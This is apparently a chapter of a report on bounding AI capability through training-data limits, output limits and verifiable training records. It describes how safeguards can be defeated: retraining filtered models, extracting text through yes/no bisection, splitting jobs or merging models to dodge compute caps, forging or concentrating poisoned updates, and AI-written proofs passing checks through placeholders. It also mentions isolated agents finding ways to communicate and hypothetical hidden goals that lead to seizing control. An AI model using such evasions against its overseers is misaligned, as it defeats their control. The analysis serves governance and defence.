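Developers of biological models have already limited their training data. Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. This omission made it much worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, with little loss of performance elsewhere.

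Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) ran the most systematic test in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, training protein models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. The filtered models predicted viral sequences less well at every size, while their results on other proteins hardly changed. Their loss in predicting the effects of mutations was statistically clear only in the two largest models.

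The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with size, as it did in the experiments on language models. This is encouraging, but in this experiment the filter only slowed improvement on the excluded subject and did not stop it. Between the smallest and largest models, the correlation between predicted and measured mutation effects in viral proteins rose by 0.071 with the filter, about a third of the 0.196 rise without it.

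The effect also did not last. Further training on the excluded proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. This took less than 1% of the compute used for the original training and cost less than $80 even for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. The tests measured predictions about proteins, not the ability to cause harm, and each configuration had only one training run.

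Evo 2's developers withheld some data from its training, but Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) found in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* that further training could quickly recover some of the excluded knowledge. Some relevant signals were present in the model's internal representations even before this further training. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that such exclusions slow down or deter misuse without blocking it.

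Language models seem to resist relearning better than protein models, but the comparison is rough. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a single run of the attack in *Deep Ignorance* would also cost only about $50 if the attacker already had suitable text. Given this weakness, *DETER* (2026) investigates whether developers can use the withheld text to make a model harder to retrain on the subject.

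If the operator of a training interface keeps the trained model on its own machines and applies the same data limit to later fine-tuning, users cannot simply train the missing subject back in. Once others have the weights, anyone among them with the data and a modest amount of computing power can do so.

### Why omission is not ignorance

A model can sometimes work out a fact that no training document states. Treutlein and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024 by fine-tuning a language model on the distances between well-known cities and one city that appeared only under a code name. A filter for statements of the city's identity would have removed nothing from this data, yet the trained model could say that the city was Paris and answer questions about it. The distances identify the city because only one place on Earth is about 340 km from London, 880 km from Berlin and 1,050 km from Madrid.

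The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complicated patterns. The model had also learned a great deal about Paris in earlier training, so it only had to connect the code name to that city. Inferring something about a subject missing from all of its training would be much harder.

Later evidence from protein models is mixed. Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering mainly affected the virus families they had removed and that models did not readily compensate by generalizing from other families, which supports limiting training data. But when they further trained a filtered model on laboratory measurements of permitted, non-viral proteins, its predictions for viral proteins also improved. This closed between a third and two-thirds of its original gap with the unfiltered model, depending on the benchmark. The unfiltered model improved more from the same training and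 stayed ahead.

Even false text can teach a model something useful. O'Brien and colleagues wrote documents with deliberate errors about dangerous biology, hoping to make their filtered models more robustly ignorant of the subject. Training on them often raised the models' test scores instead. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to exploit patterns in the questions, so the higher scores may not reflect real knowledge.

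*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether dangerous capabilities can emerge from harmless data that a filter has approved. There is good reason to expect this in sufficiently strong models, because people used earlier knowledge to work out the dangerous techniques in today's textbooks and papers, and any useful scientific corpus would include most of that knowledge. A model with 7 billion parameters probably cannot repeat that work, but this is weak evidence about models that can carry out long research projects.

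A model can also use information in its prompt that it never learned in training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about dangerous biology and gave their models a passage containing the answer to each. The models trained on filtered data then performed well, because filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read a scientific text. Adding a safeguard after training made it harder for the models to use the passages, but no combination of defences withstood further training together with supplied documents. O'Brien has since argued that, for this reason, filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight models.

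A model that only repeats easily found information adds little, because a person could look it up without the model. This argument is less convincing for a model that can combine several papers, explain them to a beginner and correct the beginner's mistakes. In a hosted service, the same ability can be an advantage, since an operator can supply sensitive documents to trusted users and withhold them from everyone else.

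Computer security is probably the hardest subject to filter. A model that can find and repair a fault in a program has most of the skill needed to exploit it. An operator could remove hacking manuals from the training data, but getting rid of the skill would also require removing a large part of the programming text. That would remove much of the reason for training the model.

### Admitting only a narrow domain

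A narrow corpus avoids many of these problems because it contains no material for most skills. A transformer trained from scratch only on chess games cannot write a persuasive letter in English, however large it is. A narrow corpus therefore comes close to a real bound on skills unrelated to it.

Restricting training data to one domain offers no protection within that domain. A protein model trains on very narrow data, but it can become more dangerous as it gets better at modeling proteins. The operator has to judge whether the domain is safe at the highest capability that training at the permitted scale could produce.

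The boundary between subjects is also weaker when they share a language. Roland and colleagues trained a model with 26 million parameters on short children's stories sorted into 48 topics. When they left out stories about deadlines, the model predicted such stories as well as an ordinary model did 65% of the way through its training. The other topics contained most of what it needed, such as grammar and the usual course of a story. Excluding one topic from a corpus of similar texts therefore limits a model much less than excluding all English, as with a chess model.

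Restricting training data to one source may not restrict the subjects it covers. Wikipedia is a single website, but it covers medicine, politics, war and computing. Shilov and colleagues found that removing Wikipedia's biology articles left some biology in articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

A model trained only on scientific literature would still encounter many of the subjects that worry safety researchers. Roland and colleagues built their virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics datasets from repositories of research papers. A science-only corpus covering the usual disciplines would also contain psychology, economics and studies of persuasion, so a model could learn a good deal about how people think and make decisions. Computer science papers describe operating systems, networks and AI, including methods for monitoring AI systems. Chen and colleagues propose filtering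 out AI research that describes how a model could deceive its developers or sabotage their work.

An operator could go further and admit only papers from fields such as astronomy and geology. Even these papers describe software and name the people who wrote it, so a model would learn that programmers and computers exist. But it would probably learn little about how to attack a computer, which for most purposes matters more than whether it learns that computers exist.

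Developers could also admit only text written before a certain date. Documents written before 1930 cannot describe the structure of DNA, nuclear fission or electronic computers, because nobody had discovered or built them yet. A document's date is also usually easier to establish than whether its content is dangerous. But a model trained only on old text could still be harmful, because that text contains plenty of material on deception, politics and war, including the poison gases of the First World War.

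Dates can also be wrong. A modern edition of an old novel may have a new introduction, and a library may list a reprint under the year of the original. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents can plant a backdoor. They studied deliberate poisoning, but their result is still a reason not to dismiss a small number of misdated documents. Training a model only on text from before a known discovery would also test inference more cleanly than the Paris experiment, because researchers could see whether the model works out the discovery without having read about it.

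Narrow corpora are usually small, which also limits scale. The Wikipedia model had about 15 training tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a model the size of specification B would need more than 900 billion tokens, around 250 times as many as the Wikipedia corpus contained. Users could get around this limit by repeating the text or generating more of it, so an operator who relies on the limit has to restrict both.

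### What a data limit must state

Knowing that a dataset was "filtered" tells a reader very little about what the trained model can do. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that developers often don't report how much data they removed, and cites a test in which filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Tests of the trained model are more informative. For example, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) places its language model among the strongest on a test of practical virology knowledge.

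To bind, a data limit has to be specific about at least five things:

| What it must state | Example of a rule | Gap if the rule is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Only these archives, in these fixed versions | The contents can change while the dataset's name stays the same |
| Content | No text on these subjects, as judged by this filter at this cutoff | A filter for duplicates or explicit content can pass as a safety filter |
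| Quantity | At most 4 billion tokens, with a stated limit on repetition and an estimate of the harmful text missed | A tiny error rate can leave hundreds of millions of harmful tokens |
| Provenance of synthetic examples | The name of the model that wrote them and the data it trained on | A teacher can pass on knowledge that the filter removed |
| Earlier training | Every base model met the same limit | The trained model keeps what its base model knew |

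The rule on synthetic text is necessary even when the examples look harmless, since distillation can transfer skills, and a model can pick up hidden traits from unrelated text. A cautious operator would count everything that contributed to a model, directly or through a teacher:

seen(*M*) = *D* ∪ seen(*B*) ∪ seen(*T*₁) ∪ … ∪ seen(*T*ₖ),

where *D* is the data for the current job, *B* is the base model and *T*₁ to *T*ₖ are the teachers that wrote any of the examples. The limit holds only if everything in seen(*M*) complies with it. This overstates what a student learns, because a teacher passes on only part of its knowledge. But an operator who wants to count less would need evidence about which part.

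Suppose a user requests fine-tuning on an approved collection of geology papers and names the model from specification B as the base. The data field contains only geology, but the trained model can still write code, imitate a fraudster and discuss virology, because the base model learned to do so from B's 15 trillion tokens. To get a model restricted to geology, the operator would have to train one from scratch on geology alone or start from a base model trained only on geology.

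## Limits on outputs and on what they can reach

A model fine-tuned on geology papers keeps the skills of its base model, but those skills can do little harm if the service returns only the name of a mineral. An output limit restricts what a trained model may return and what its outputs can reach, such as other programs, a laboratory or the internet. An operator can apply it after training, even if limits on scale and data failed to keep the model weak.

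### Seven kinds of output

The table assumes a vocabulary of about 131,000 tokens, so each token carries at most 17 bits.

| Output | What can go wrong | Who or what can check it | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label (yes or no) | The label is wrong or unfair, or a user searches for items with a dangerous label | Known cases, later trials | 1 bit |
| Number (a probability with three decimals) | The number is overconfident, or the forecast changes the event | The event itself, once it happens | 10 bits |
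| Molecular structure (a protein of 300 amino acids) | The molecule is harmful | Screening software, then laboratory tests | 1,300 bits |
| Formal proof (1,000 tokens) | It proves a different statement from the one people wanted | A proof checker for the steps, an expert for the statement | 17,000 bits |
| Free text (1,000 tokens) | Falsehoods, manipulation, dangerous instructions | A reader, who may know less than the model | 17,000 bits |
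| Executable code (1,000 tokens) | Faults, hidden functions, an attack on the machine that runs it | Tests, reviewers, proofs of particular properties | 17,000 bits |
| Tool call (50 tokens) | An action that nobody can undo, such as a payment | A permission system or a person, before the call runs | 850 bits |

Labels and numbers are usually the easiest outputs to check. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, gives the example of a model that classifies chemicals as useful drugs or not. Doctors still run the trials, which should catch a wrong label before many patients take the drug. Free text is much harder to check. Branwen cites Stuart Armstrong's point that an AI system's summary of a plan may leave out the drawback that matters most to people, and adds that users check less as they come to trust a system.

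A tool call takes effect as soon as the software carries it out, so it must be checked beforehand. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes to install a software patch. A second model estimates the likely consequences, and the deployment software compares those estimates with fixed thresholds before allowing the installation.

The amount of information in an output is a poor measure of its danger. A program can release a large payment in response to a single "yes", while a long essay has no effect until somebody reads it.

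### Counting the bits

A limit on each answer means little without a limit on the number of answers. If every answer comes from *M* possibilities, then *N* answers carry at most

*N* × log₂ *M* bits.

A yes-or-no answer carries one bit. A reply of 1,000 tokens carries up to 17,000 bits, or about 2 kilobytes. A million yes-or-no answers carry 125 kilobytes, about as much as 59 replies of that length can carry.

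A user may be able to extract a written reply from a model that only answers yes or no. For each token, the user asks whether its number in the vocabulary lies in the upper half, then keeps halving the range. Seventeen questions identify a token, so 17,000 questions recover a 1,000-token reply. An operator can block this by allowing only a fixed set of questions as well as a fixed set of answers. Refusals also carry information. If a service can answer "yes", "no" or "no comment", each answer can carry up to 1.58 bits.

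A cap on answers also has to limit the combined total for everyone who might pool their results. If the cap is 100 answers per account, someone with 10,000 accounts can still get a million.

Such caps work best against bulk copying. The weights of a model from specification B take up about 10¹² bits, so a million yes-or-no answers could convey only a millionth of them. Distillation needs far less data, but a user limited to 1,000 replies a day would still take more than two years to collect the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used. Caps help much less when the user already has most of what they need. For example, someone with a million candidate molecules needs only twenty bits from the model to learn which one to make.

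### How a text predictor becomes an agent

Output limits can work because a plan has no effect until something carries it out. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter imagine a subroutine that works out which keystrokes would get computers manufactured, using emails and a bank account. The computers don't get made until some other program sends the emails and makes the payments.

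A short program can supply the missing connection:

1. The program writes a goal and a list of available commands at the start of a text.
2. The model predicts how the text continues. Its training data contains many records of people working at computers, so a likely continuation is a sensible command.
3. The program runs that command.
4. The program appends the result to the text.
5. The program returns to step 2, and stops when the model writes an agreed closing word or the number of cycles reaches a limit.

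If *M* is the model, *E* runs a command and returns the result, and *x*ₜ is the text after *t* cycles, then

*y*ₜ = *M*(*x*ₜ) and *x*ₜ₊₁ = *x*ₜ + *y*ₜ + *E*(*y*ₜ),

where the plus signs mean joining texts end to end.

Suppose a model is given the goal of finding out why a website is down and repairing it. Its first command lists recent errors, and the result shows that the disk is full. Its second lists the largest files, which are old logs, and its third deletes them. The model only predicted text at each step, and its weights never changed, but the system as a whole pursued a goal and altered a computer.

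The training specification includes none of this. It consists of a transformer, next-token prediction and a dataset, and would be the same if nobody wrote the loop. A reviewer cannot tell from it whether the model will be used to answer questions or to run a server.

Removing tool calls from a hosted service does not stop users from running the model in a loop. A user's own program can send text to the service, run the reply and send back the result, and a person can do the same more slowly by copying and pasting. Even a model that can only answer yes or no can drive a loop if another program proposes commands and runs those that get a yes.

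The operator has more control over what the commands can reach. A loop that can read files but not change them cannot delete the logs, and one without network access should not be able to contact other machines. The operator also has to test these barriers because they can fail, as when OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents found a way to communicate.

### Whether tools turn into agents

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, introduced the idea of "tool AI". In his later description, quoted in Branwen's essay, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, but the tool displays the result while the agent carries out the action. Karnofsky's example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one, but leaves the driving to the user. He saw no reason for such a system to trick anyone, and expected future AI to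 work this way by default.

Branwen argues that tools tend to become agents, partly for economic reasons. Suppose a model takes 10 seconds to propose each step of a job and a person takes 50 seconds to approve it. An infinitely fast model would shorten the cycle only from 60 seconds to 50, but removing the person would shorten it to 10. People also stop adding much as the model improves. In "advanced chess", where humans and programs play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, human errors, such as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

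Branwen's second reason is that agents should be more intelligent than tools. A system that chooses which data to study, which experiment to run and how long to think can learn more from the same resources. An agent can also act as a tool by only answering, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

The second reason is weaker as an objection to output limits. The comparison depends on the agent having enough data to learn when acting is useful, and it doesn't show how large the advantage is. Many of the choices on Branwen's list, such as which parts of an input to attend to, happen inside the model or during training, so a model can make all of them and still return only a label.

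The economic argument is harder to answer, although Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents. Developers such as DeepSeek now train models specifically for agent work, which is consistent with the essay's argument. Operators will therefore probably face steady pressure to relax output limits, especially those that require a person to approve every step.

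### Imitating people

Some researchers think how a model learns matters more than what its outputs can reach. Cohen and Hutter argue that an advanced AI trained only to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they did. A system that gained such control and accepted extinction would be a very poor imitation of a human, and training pushes toward good imitation.

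Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments for the opposite view. In one, training produces a hidden subroutine with its own goal, which imitates people until deployment and then seizes control. They reply that during training this subroutine would be useful only for passing along the output of whatever part of the network actually predicts human behaviour. They say a rock could do that, so training should replace the subroutine with something simpler or more useful. They admit that this argument is not conclusive.

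The best reply is that human limits may not carry over to a machine that imitates humans. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that developers train models on nearly everything people have written, rather than on one person. Computers can also add fast search to a model and run millions of copies that communicate far faster than people can. The history of individual humans is weak evidence of what a million fast copies of a skilled human could do. Cohen and Hutter can still answer that each copy would object to extinction, as humans usually do.

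*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) gives a different reply, that there is no reason to expect pure imitation to exceed the ability of the people imitated. The two replies are compatible, because a large group can achieve more than any of its members. But the second means that the safety of imitation comes with a limit on capability, which developers have mostly not accepted. They follow imitation with reinforcement learning, which rewards results, so Cohen and Hutter's argument does not cover the strongest current models. Their argument also concerns only extinction, and a faithful imitation of a fraudster will still commit fraud if somebody connects it to email.

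### Scientist AI

At LawZero, a nonprofit research group, Yoshua Bengio leads the best-developed attempt to build a powerful AI system that is not an agent. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson et al., 2026) describes the plan and divides agency into three parts: affordances (the actions available to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. Scientist AI is meant to be highly intelligent, with few affordances and almost no goals.

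The design first changes the training data. Instead of learning that "the Sun revolves around the Earth", the model would learn that Ptolemy wrote this, which is true even though the claim itself is false. The model has to estimate separately whether the claim is true. This change should make the model less likely to adopt the goals and errors of the people who wrote the text.

Training then rewards accurate probabilities and never uses the consequences of publishing them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls this consequence-invariance. Its example is a number that moves up or down one step at a time and that published forecasts can influence. A predictor with perfect consequence-invariance could not steer the number toward +5 from both sides, because it would have to pull equally hard toward −5. It could still steer the number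 toward 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

The system also has an output limit. Before it releases an answer, the predictor estimates the probability of a specified harm with and without the release. The system withholds the answer if

log-odds(harm if released) − log-odds(harm if withheld) > α,

where α is a threshold that people choose. If releasing an answer raises the probability of harm from 1% to 2%, the difference is about 0.70.

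Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the probability of training a dangerous predictor is at most

*C* × *R*.

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with similar loss, before training favours any of them, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. For illustration, if one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training could raise that share a thousandfold, the probability would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that both quantities are small but does not measure them for a real system. It gives requirements for converting the training data, but not a finished method.

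One commenter on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* objected that the paper draws too sharp a line between agents and non-agents. For example, a model trained to classify chess moves by quality becomes a player once someone uses its labels to choose moves. Another commenter replied that agents are worrying because training selected their outputs to cause certain outcomes, even when people try to prevent them, whereas a truthful predictor gives the same answer whatever people intend to do with it. This reply seems right about hidden goals, but it is much less reassuring about a user who deliberately builds a loop that acts on the model's outputs.

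*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* also argues that the system, if asked how to cure cancer, might list steps that include building an agent, and that it could not run experiments, which are often necessary to separate causes from correlations. Human scientists could run them on its advice, and the original proposal includes using the system's probabilities to design them, but a laboratory where AI systems run experiments directly would probably work faster.

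Even if the mathematics holds, the guarantee mostly concerns the predictor's disposition. Bengio and colleagues exclude misuse, adversarial queries and the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. They also exclude harm from honest mistakes, because their argument covers only disasters that require either many coordinated errors or very large errors. The predictor could be extremely capable, so the safety of the whole system would still depend on what people ask it and what they connect it to.

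### Proofs that a computer can check

Formal proofs are the strongest case for a restricted output because their correctness does not depend on trusting the model. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a programming language for writing such proofs, a small program called the kernel checks every step. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a proof that passes without unproved assumptions can be wrong only if the checker is wrong.

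In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean. Nobody could have reviewed that much by hand in a day, but the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Volunteers wrote the statement of the hypothesis in a separate file that used only Lean's standard mathematical library, already reviewed by experts. Two independent tools confirmed that the proof established exactly that statement. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof.

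Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. This check matters because an author can declare a new axiom or leave a placeholder that makes Lean accept a result without proof. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites an audit that rejected 19 of 44 AI-written proofs for relying on this placeholder, although Lean had compiled all of them.

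A checker confirms that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that the statement means what people think it means. theHigherGeometer (2026), a social media account, quotes an estimate that for around 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems published with Lean code, the code did not contain a statement of the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. *AI4SLT* (2026) reports three wrong formal statements that repeated AI reviews missed before a human found counterexamples.

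Lean's conventions can also mislead a reader. As *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) explains, Lean defines 2/0 as 0 and, for natural numbers, 2 − 3 as 0. The familiar rule (*a* − *b*) + *b* = *a* therefore fails for *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, because the left side equals 3.

Checkers can have bugs too. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) lists three that OpenAI's internal models helped to find, each of which allowed a proof of a false statement. All three required deliberately constructed input, so they matter most when the proof's author is untrusted, as an AI system may be. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) describes an earlier bug that worked even against the recommended method for checking dishonest proofs. Developers have fixed all four.

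In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports not having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in a proof checker unless somebody asked it to. Breitner still wrote a checker with a proof that it never accepts a false statement, and the Lean community used it to check the Riemann proof. When several independent checkers agree, the remaining risk from the checkers looks small.

Lean source files can also run code while a computer processes them, so a proof file can contain code that attacks the machine checking it. The Lean community avoided this by running the checkers on an export that contains the proof but none of the code. An operator can restrict the output further by discarding the proof after checking it and releasing only the word "proved". This reduces 17 million lines to one bit, but loses any new ideas in the proof.

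Formal proofs can also make software safer, but only within the limits of what they cover. In kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, an AI agent ran more than 105 million tests on a compression program that other agents had written and verified in Lean. It found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it found a serious one in the software that runs every Lean program. It also found a bug in an unverified part of the compression program that made the program crash.

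A proof that a whole AI system is safe would need a formal definition of "safe", and *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) notes that such a proof leaves the same gap between the theorem and what people wanted. Most useful requests, such as those for a good letter or a wise policy, have no exact formal statement, so an operator who allows only proofs gives up most uses of a language model. A valid proof can also be harmful, for example if it reveals a weakness in a widely used cipher.

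### The ability stays in the weights

Every output limit in this section restricts the ways a model can cause harm, but the model's weights still contain what it has learned. The last step of a language model multiplies a list of numbers by a table with one column for each token. In a model from specification B, this table has 8,192 × 131,000 entries, or about 1.1 billion. A developer can turn the model into a yes-or-no classifier by replacing the table with a single column of 8,192 entries and fine-tuning that column, leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

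Anyone with the weights can reverse the change by putting the old table back. Without the old table, they could train a new one on ordinary text. Training it on a billion tokens, with the other parameters fixed, would take about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 1/45,000 of the original training compute. If the developer also fine-tuned the rest of the model as a classifier, the model might lose some of its writing ability, but further training could probably restore much of it.

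Giving a new output table to a model trained from scratch only to judge chess moves would not enable it to write. The narrow training data and objective limit its capability, and its small set of possible outputs is a consequence of them.

An output limit on a general model, like the restrictions that separate Anthropic's Fable from Mythos, lies outside the weights. It holds only while the operator keeps the weights secure and controls every program that can use them. A training interface could break that control by accepting the yes-or-no classifier as a base model. A user could then select next-token prediction and a dataset of ordinary text, and get back a model that generates text.

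## Putting the limits into the interface and checking them

A defender of declarative interfaces could agree that scale, data and outputs need limits, but argue that the interface can enforce them. The form already has fields for size and data, and its maintainers could easily add fields for total compute or type of output. The service could then refuse any request that exceeds a limit.

This is correct. Let *q*(*s*) be a quantity that the interface can measure for a specification *s*, such as total training compute, and let *Q* be its cap. To bound capability at a level *c*, an operator needs two statements to be true:

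1. Every permitted specification has *q*(*s*) ≤ *Q*.
2. Every model trained with *q*(*s*) ≤ *Q* has capability at most *c*.

An interface can guarantee that a training run stays within the declared limits. Only evidence about machine learning can show that those limits also bound the trained model's capability, and this is much more plausible for a low cap or narrow data than for the values a leading laboratory would want. A list of approved components establishes neither. The declarative form alone therefore does not bound capability, but quantities that the user declares and the interface enforces may.

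### Specification B with limits

The table shows how specification B might look on a form with such fields. The architecture, objective and optimizer stay the same.

| Field | Value | When the operator can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Random, from a public generator and a recorded seed | Before training |
| Total compute | At most 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, including every earlier run that contributed | Estimate before training, exact count during it |
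| Dataset | One fixed collection of 15 trillion tokens, identified by its hash | Before training |
| Synthetic text | Only from listed models, whose compute and data count toward this model's totals | Before training, but only where records exist |
| Output | Text of up to 1,000 tokens, with no tool calls | After training, on every reply |
| Deployment | The operator's own servers, for one named customer | After release, for as long as anyone has the weights |
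| Release test | Scores below stated levels, including after trial fine-tuning | After training, before release |

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The common SHA-256 function turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. If someone changes one letter of the dataset, the hash no longer matches and the interface can refuse the job. The hash doesn't show whether the contents are safe, so the poisoned number lists written for Michael would pass this check.

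An operator can also attach the completed form to the model. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes signed claims about a run's data, code, settings and hardware. The claims include the hash of the released model file, so someone who downloads the model can confirm that the claims refer to that exact file.

The rewritten specification produces the same model as the original, because B needs only 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The new fields only let the operator set a stricter value. With a cap of 10²² FLOP, for example, the run would have to stop after about 26 billion of its 15 trillion tokens.

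### Why budgets have to accumulate

A limit on each job does little if users can combine jobs. Suppose an interface caps every job at 10²⁴ FLOP, and a user submits the following seven jobs. The first six involve models with 64 billion parameters, and the last trains a new model with 8 billion.

| Job | Compute for this job (10²⁴ FLOP) | Total including ancestry (10²⁴ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Train on broad text | 1.0 | 1.0 |
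| 2. Continue from job 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 3. Fine-tune job 2's model on code | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 4. Fine-tune job 2's model on mathematics | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 5. Merge the models from jobs 3 and 4 | Almost 0 | 3.0 |
| 6. Have the merged model write 10 billion tokens | 0.0013 | 3.0 |
| 7. Train a small new model on that text | 0.0005 | 3.0 |

Every job passes the cap. The total for job 5 is 3.0 rather than 5.0 because jobs 1 and 2 count only once. Job 7 is the easiest to miss because its model starts from random weights and so has no base model. An interface that traced only base models would record 0.0005 for it instead of 3.0, which is too low by a factor of about 6,000.

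A user can also get around a cap on individual jobs by merging models. In an experiment in *MeMo* (2026), a model with 14 billion parameters had to learn from two batches of questions and answers that arrived one after the other. Training took about 24 GPU-hours on each batch and about 48 on both together. A cap of 30 GPU-hours per job would block the combined run, but a user could train one model on each batch and merge the two. The merged model was less accurate than the one trained on both batches, by 11.0% in one test and 19.1% in another. *A Broader Look at Model Merging* (2026) reports that merged models are good starting points for further training, which might narrow this gap.

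Some changes to a model require no training. In *Bench the Weights*, Faro, Lopardo and colleagues (2026) planted faults in 42 small networks and gave AI agents 25 minutes to find and reverse them by editing the weights directly. The best agent, GPT-6.2 Astra, recovered 80% of the lost performance on average. Repairing a fault is probably much easier than adding a new skill, and the largest network had only 230 million parameters. But a record of data and compute would not show such an edit. An interface can catch edited models by accepting a base model only if its hash matches one in the interface's own records.

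Even a correct total for each model leaves out failed experiments. A user could run 1,000 trials of 10²¹ FLOP each to find the best data, then train a final model on it. The trials use 10²⁴ FLOP in total, but none of them contributes weights to the final model. The operator therefore needs one budget for each model's ancestry and another for each user, and has to treat accounts that work together as one user.

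These budgets depend on records that nobody can quietly rewrite. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) gives a simple design in which each new entry includes the hash of everything before it:

*h*ₜ = SHA-256(*h*ₜ₋₁ followed by entry *t*).

If someone alters an old entry, every later hash changes, so an auditor who kept a copy of the last hash will notice. The chain does not show that an entry was true when somebody wrote it.

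### Verifying that a run matched its declaration

The operator of a training service knows what its own machines did, unless someone has tampered with them. A regulator, or another company that wants to use the model as a base, has only the operator's word for it.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a system for checking such claims on the specialized chips that large training runs use:

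1. At random times, software built into each chip saves a copy of the model weights in its memory and records their hash.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and a series of saved weights.
3. Governments track who owns each chip, and inspectors examine a random sample.
4. For every hash they find, the developer has to supply a transcript that leads to those weights.

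If a forbidden run uses a share *r* of a company's chips, and each of those chips has a chance *v* of holding a relevant record, then *n* random inspections find at least one with probability

1 − (1 − *rv*)ⁿ.

A run of 10²⁵ FLOP that lasted a month would need about 3,800 chips of the kind Shavit considers. In a company with 100,000 chips, *r* is 3.8%. If each chip saves a copy every ten days on average, *v* is about 95%, and about 63 inspections a month give a 90% chance of detecting the run. Detecting a run the size of GPT-3's would take about 30 times as many inspections. Shavit's system does not cover fine-tuning or other small runs, so it could confirm the large job behind a base model but not most of what users later do with it.

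A developer could also disguise one long run as several short ones by declaring that each started from random weights when it actually started from the weights the previous run produced. To prevent this, Shavit proposes requiring that starting weights come from a known generator and a short seed, so that an inspector can regenerate them. The first field in the rewritten specification B serves this purpose.

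The hardest part is telling whether a transcript is genuine. Repeating the whole run would take far too much compute, so Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud developed tests that need less in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). Before training, the developer hashes every example and combines the hashes into a seed, which sets both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single example would change the whole order, so a developer can't easily train on one dataset and later find another that fits the same saved weights.

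After training, the verifier looks for signs that the model recently saw the data in each part of the transcript. Choi and colleagues measure this for an example *d* and saved weights *W* as

*M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss on unseen examples − loss on *d*.

In the experiments, this measure was usually highest just after the model had trained on *d* and then declined. If the saved weights do not show this pattern, the developer probably made them up or took them from a different run. The verifier can repeat suspicious parts of the training and compare the resulting weights with the saved ones.

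When the verifier samples 1% of the data, the new tests use about 1.3% of the original training compute, plus whatever the verifier uses to repeat parts of the run. They caught several kinds of forged transcript for a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. But the memory test cannot find data that the developer never mentions, because the verifier does not know what to look for. Repeating part of the run does reveal such additions if the verifier picks the right part. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition to a few parts would go undetected, and that their method cannot yet detect backdoors, which can be inserted with 250 documents.

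The protocol also assumes that the verifier is allowed to see the developer's data, code and weights, and has hardware that can closely reproduce the training. It does not cover reinforcement learning, where nobody knows the data in advance. Choi and colleagues present their tests as useful heuristics and have not proved them secure.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) improves on this considerably. Its software records a fingerprint of the weights and the data at every update, signs the records as a chain, and replays about 1% of the updates, chosen at random. With this software, training a model with 2 billion parameters took at most 1.19 times as long. The software almost always detected added, removed and substituted data in the amounts that matter for poisoning.

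Those experiments spread the changes evenly over the run, which makes detection easier. If only a replay can expose a false update, the probability that *k* false updates all escape is 0.99ᵏ, or about 8% for 250 updates but 99% for one. An attacker would therefore do better to put all the poison into a single update. The practical version of the system also assumes that the developer cannot tamper with a disguised program running on the developer's own computer. This assumption provides less assurance than a mathematical proof, although an independent party could run the program on hardware that the developer doesn't control.

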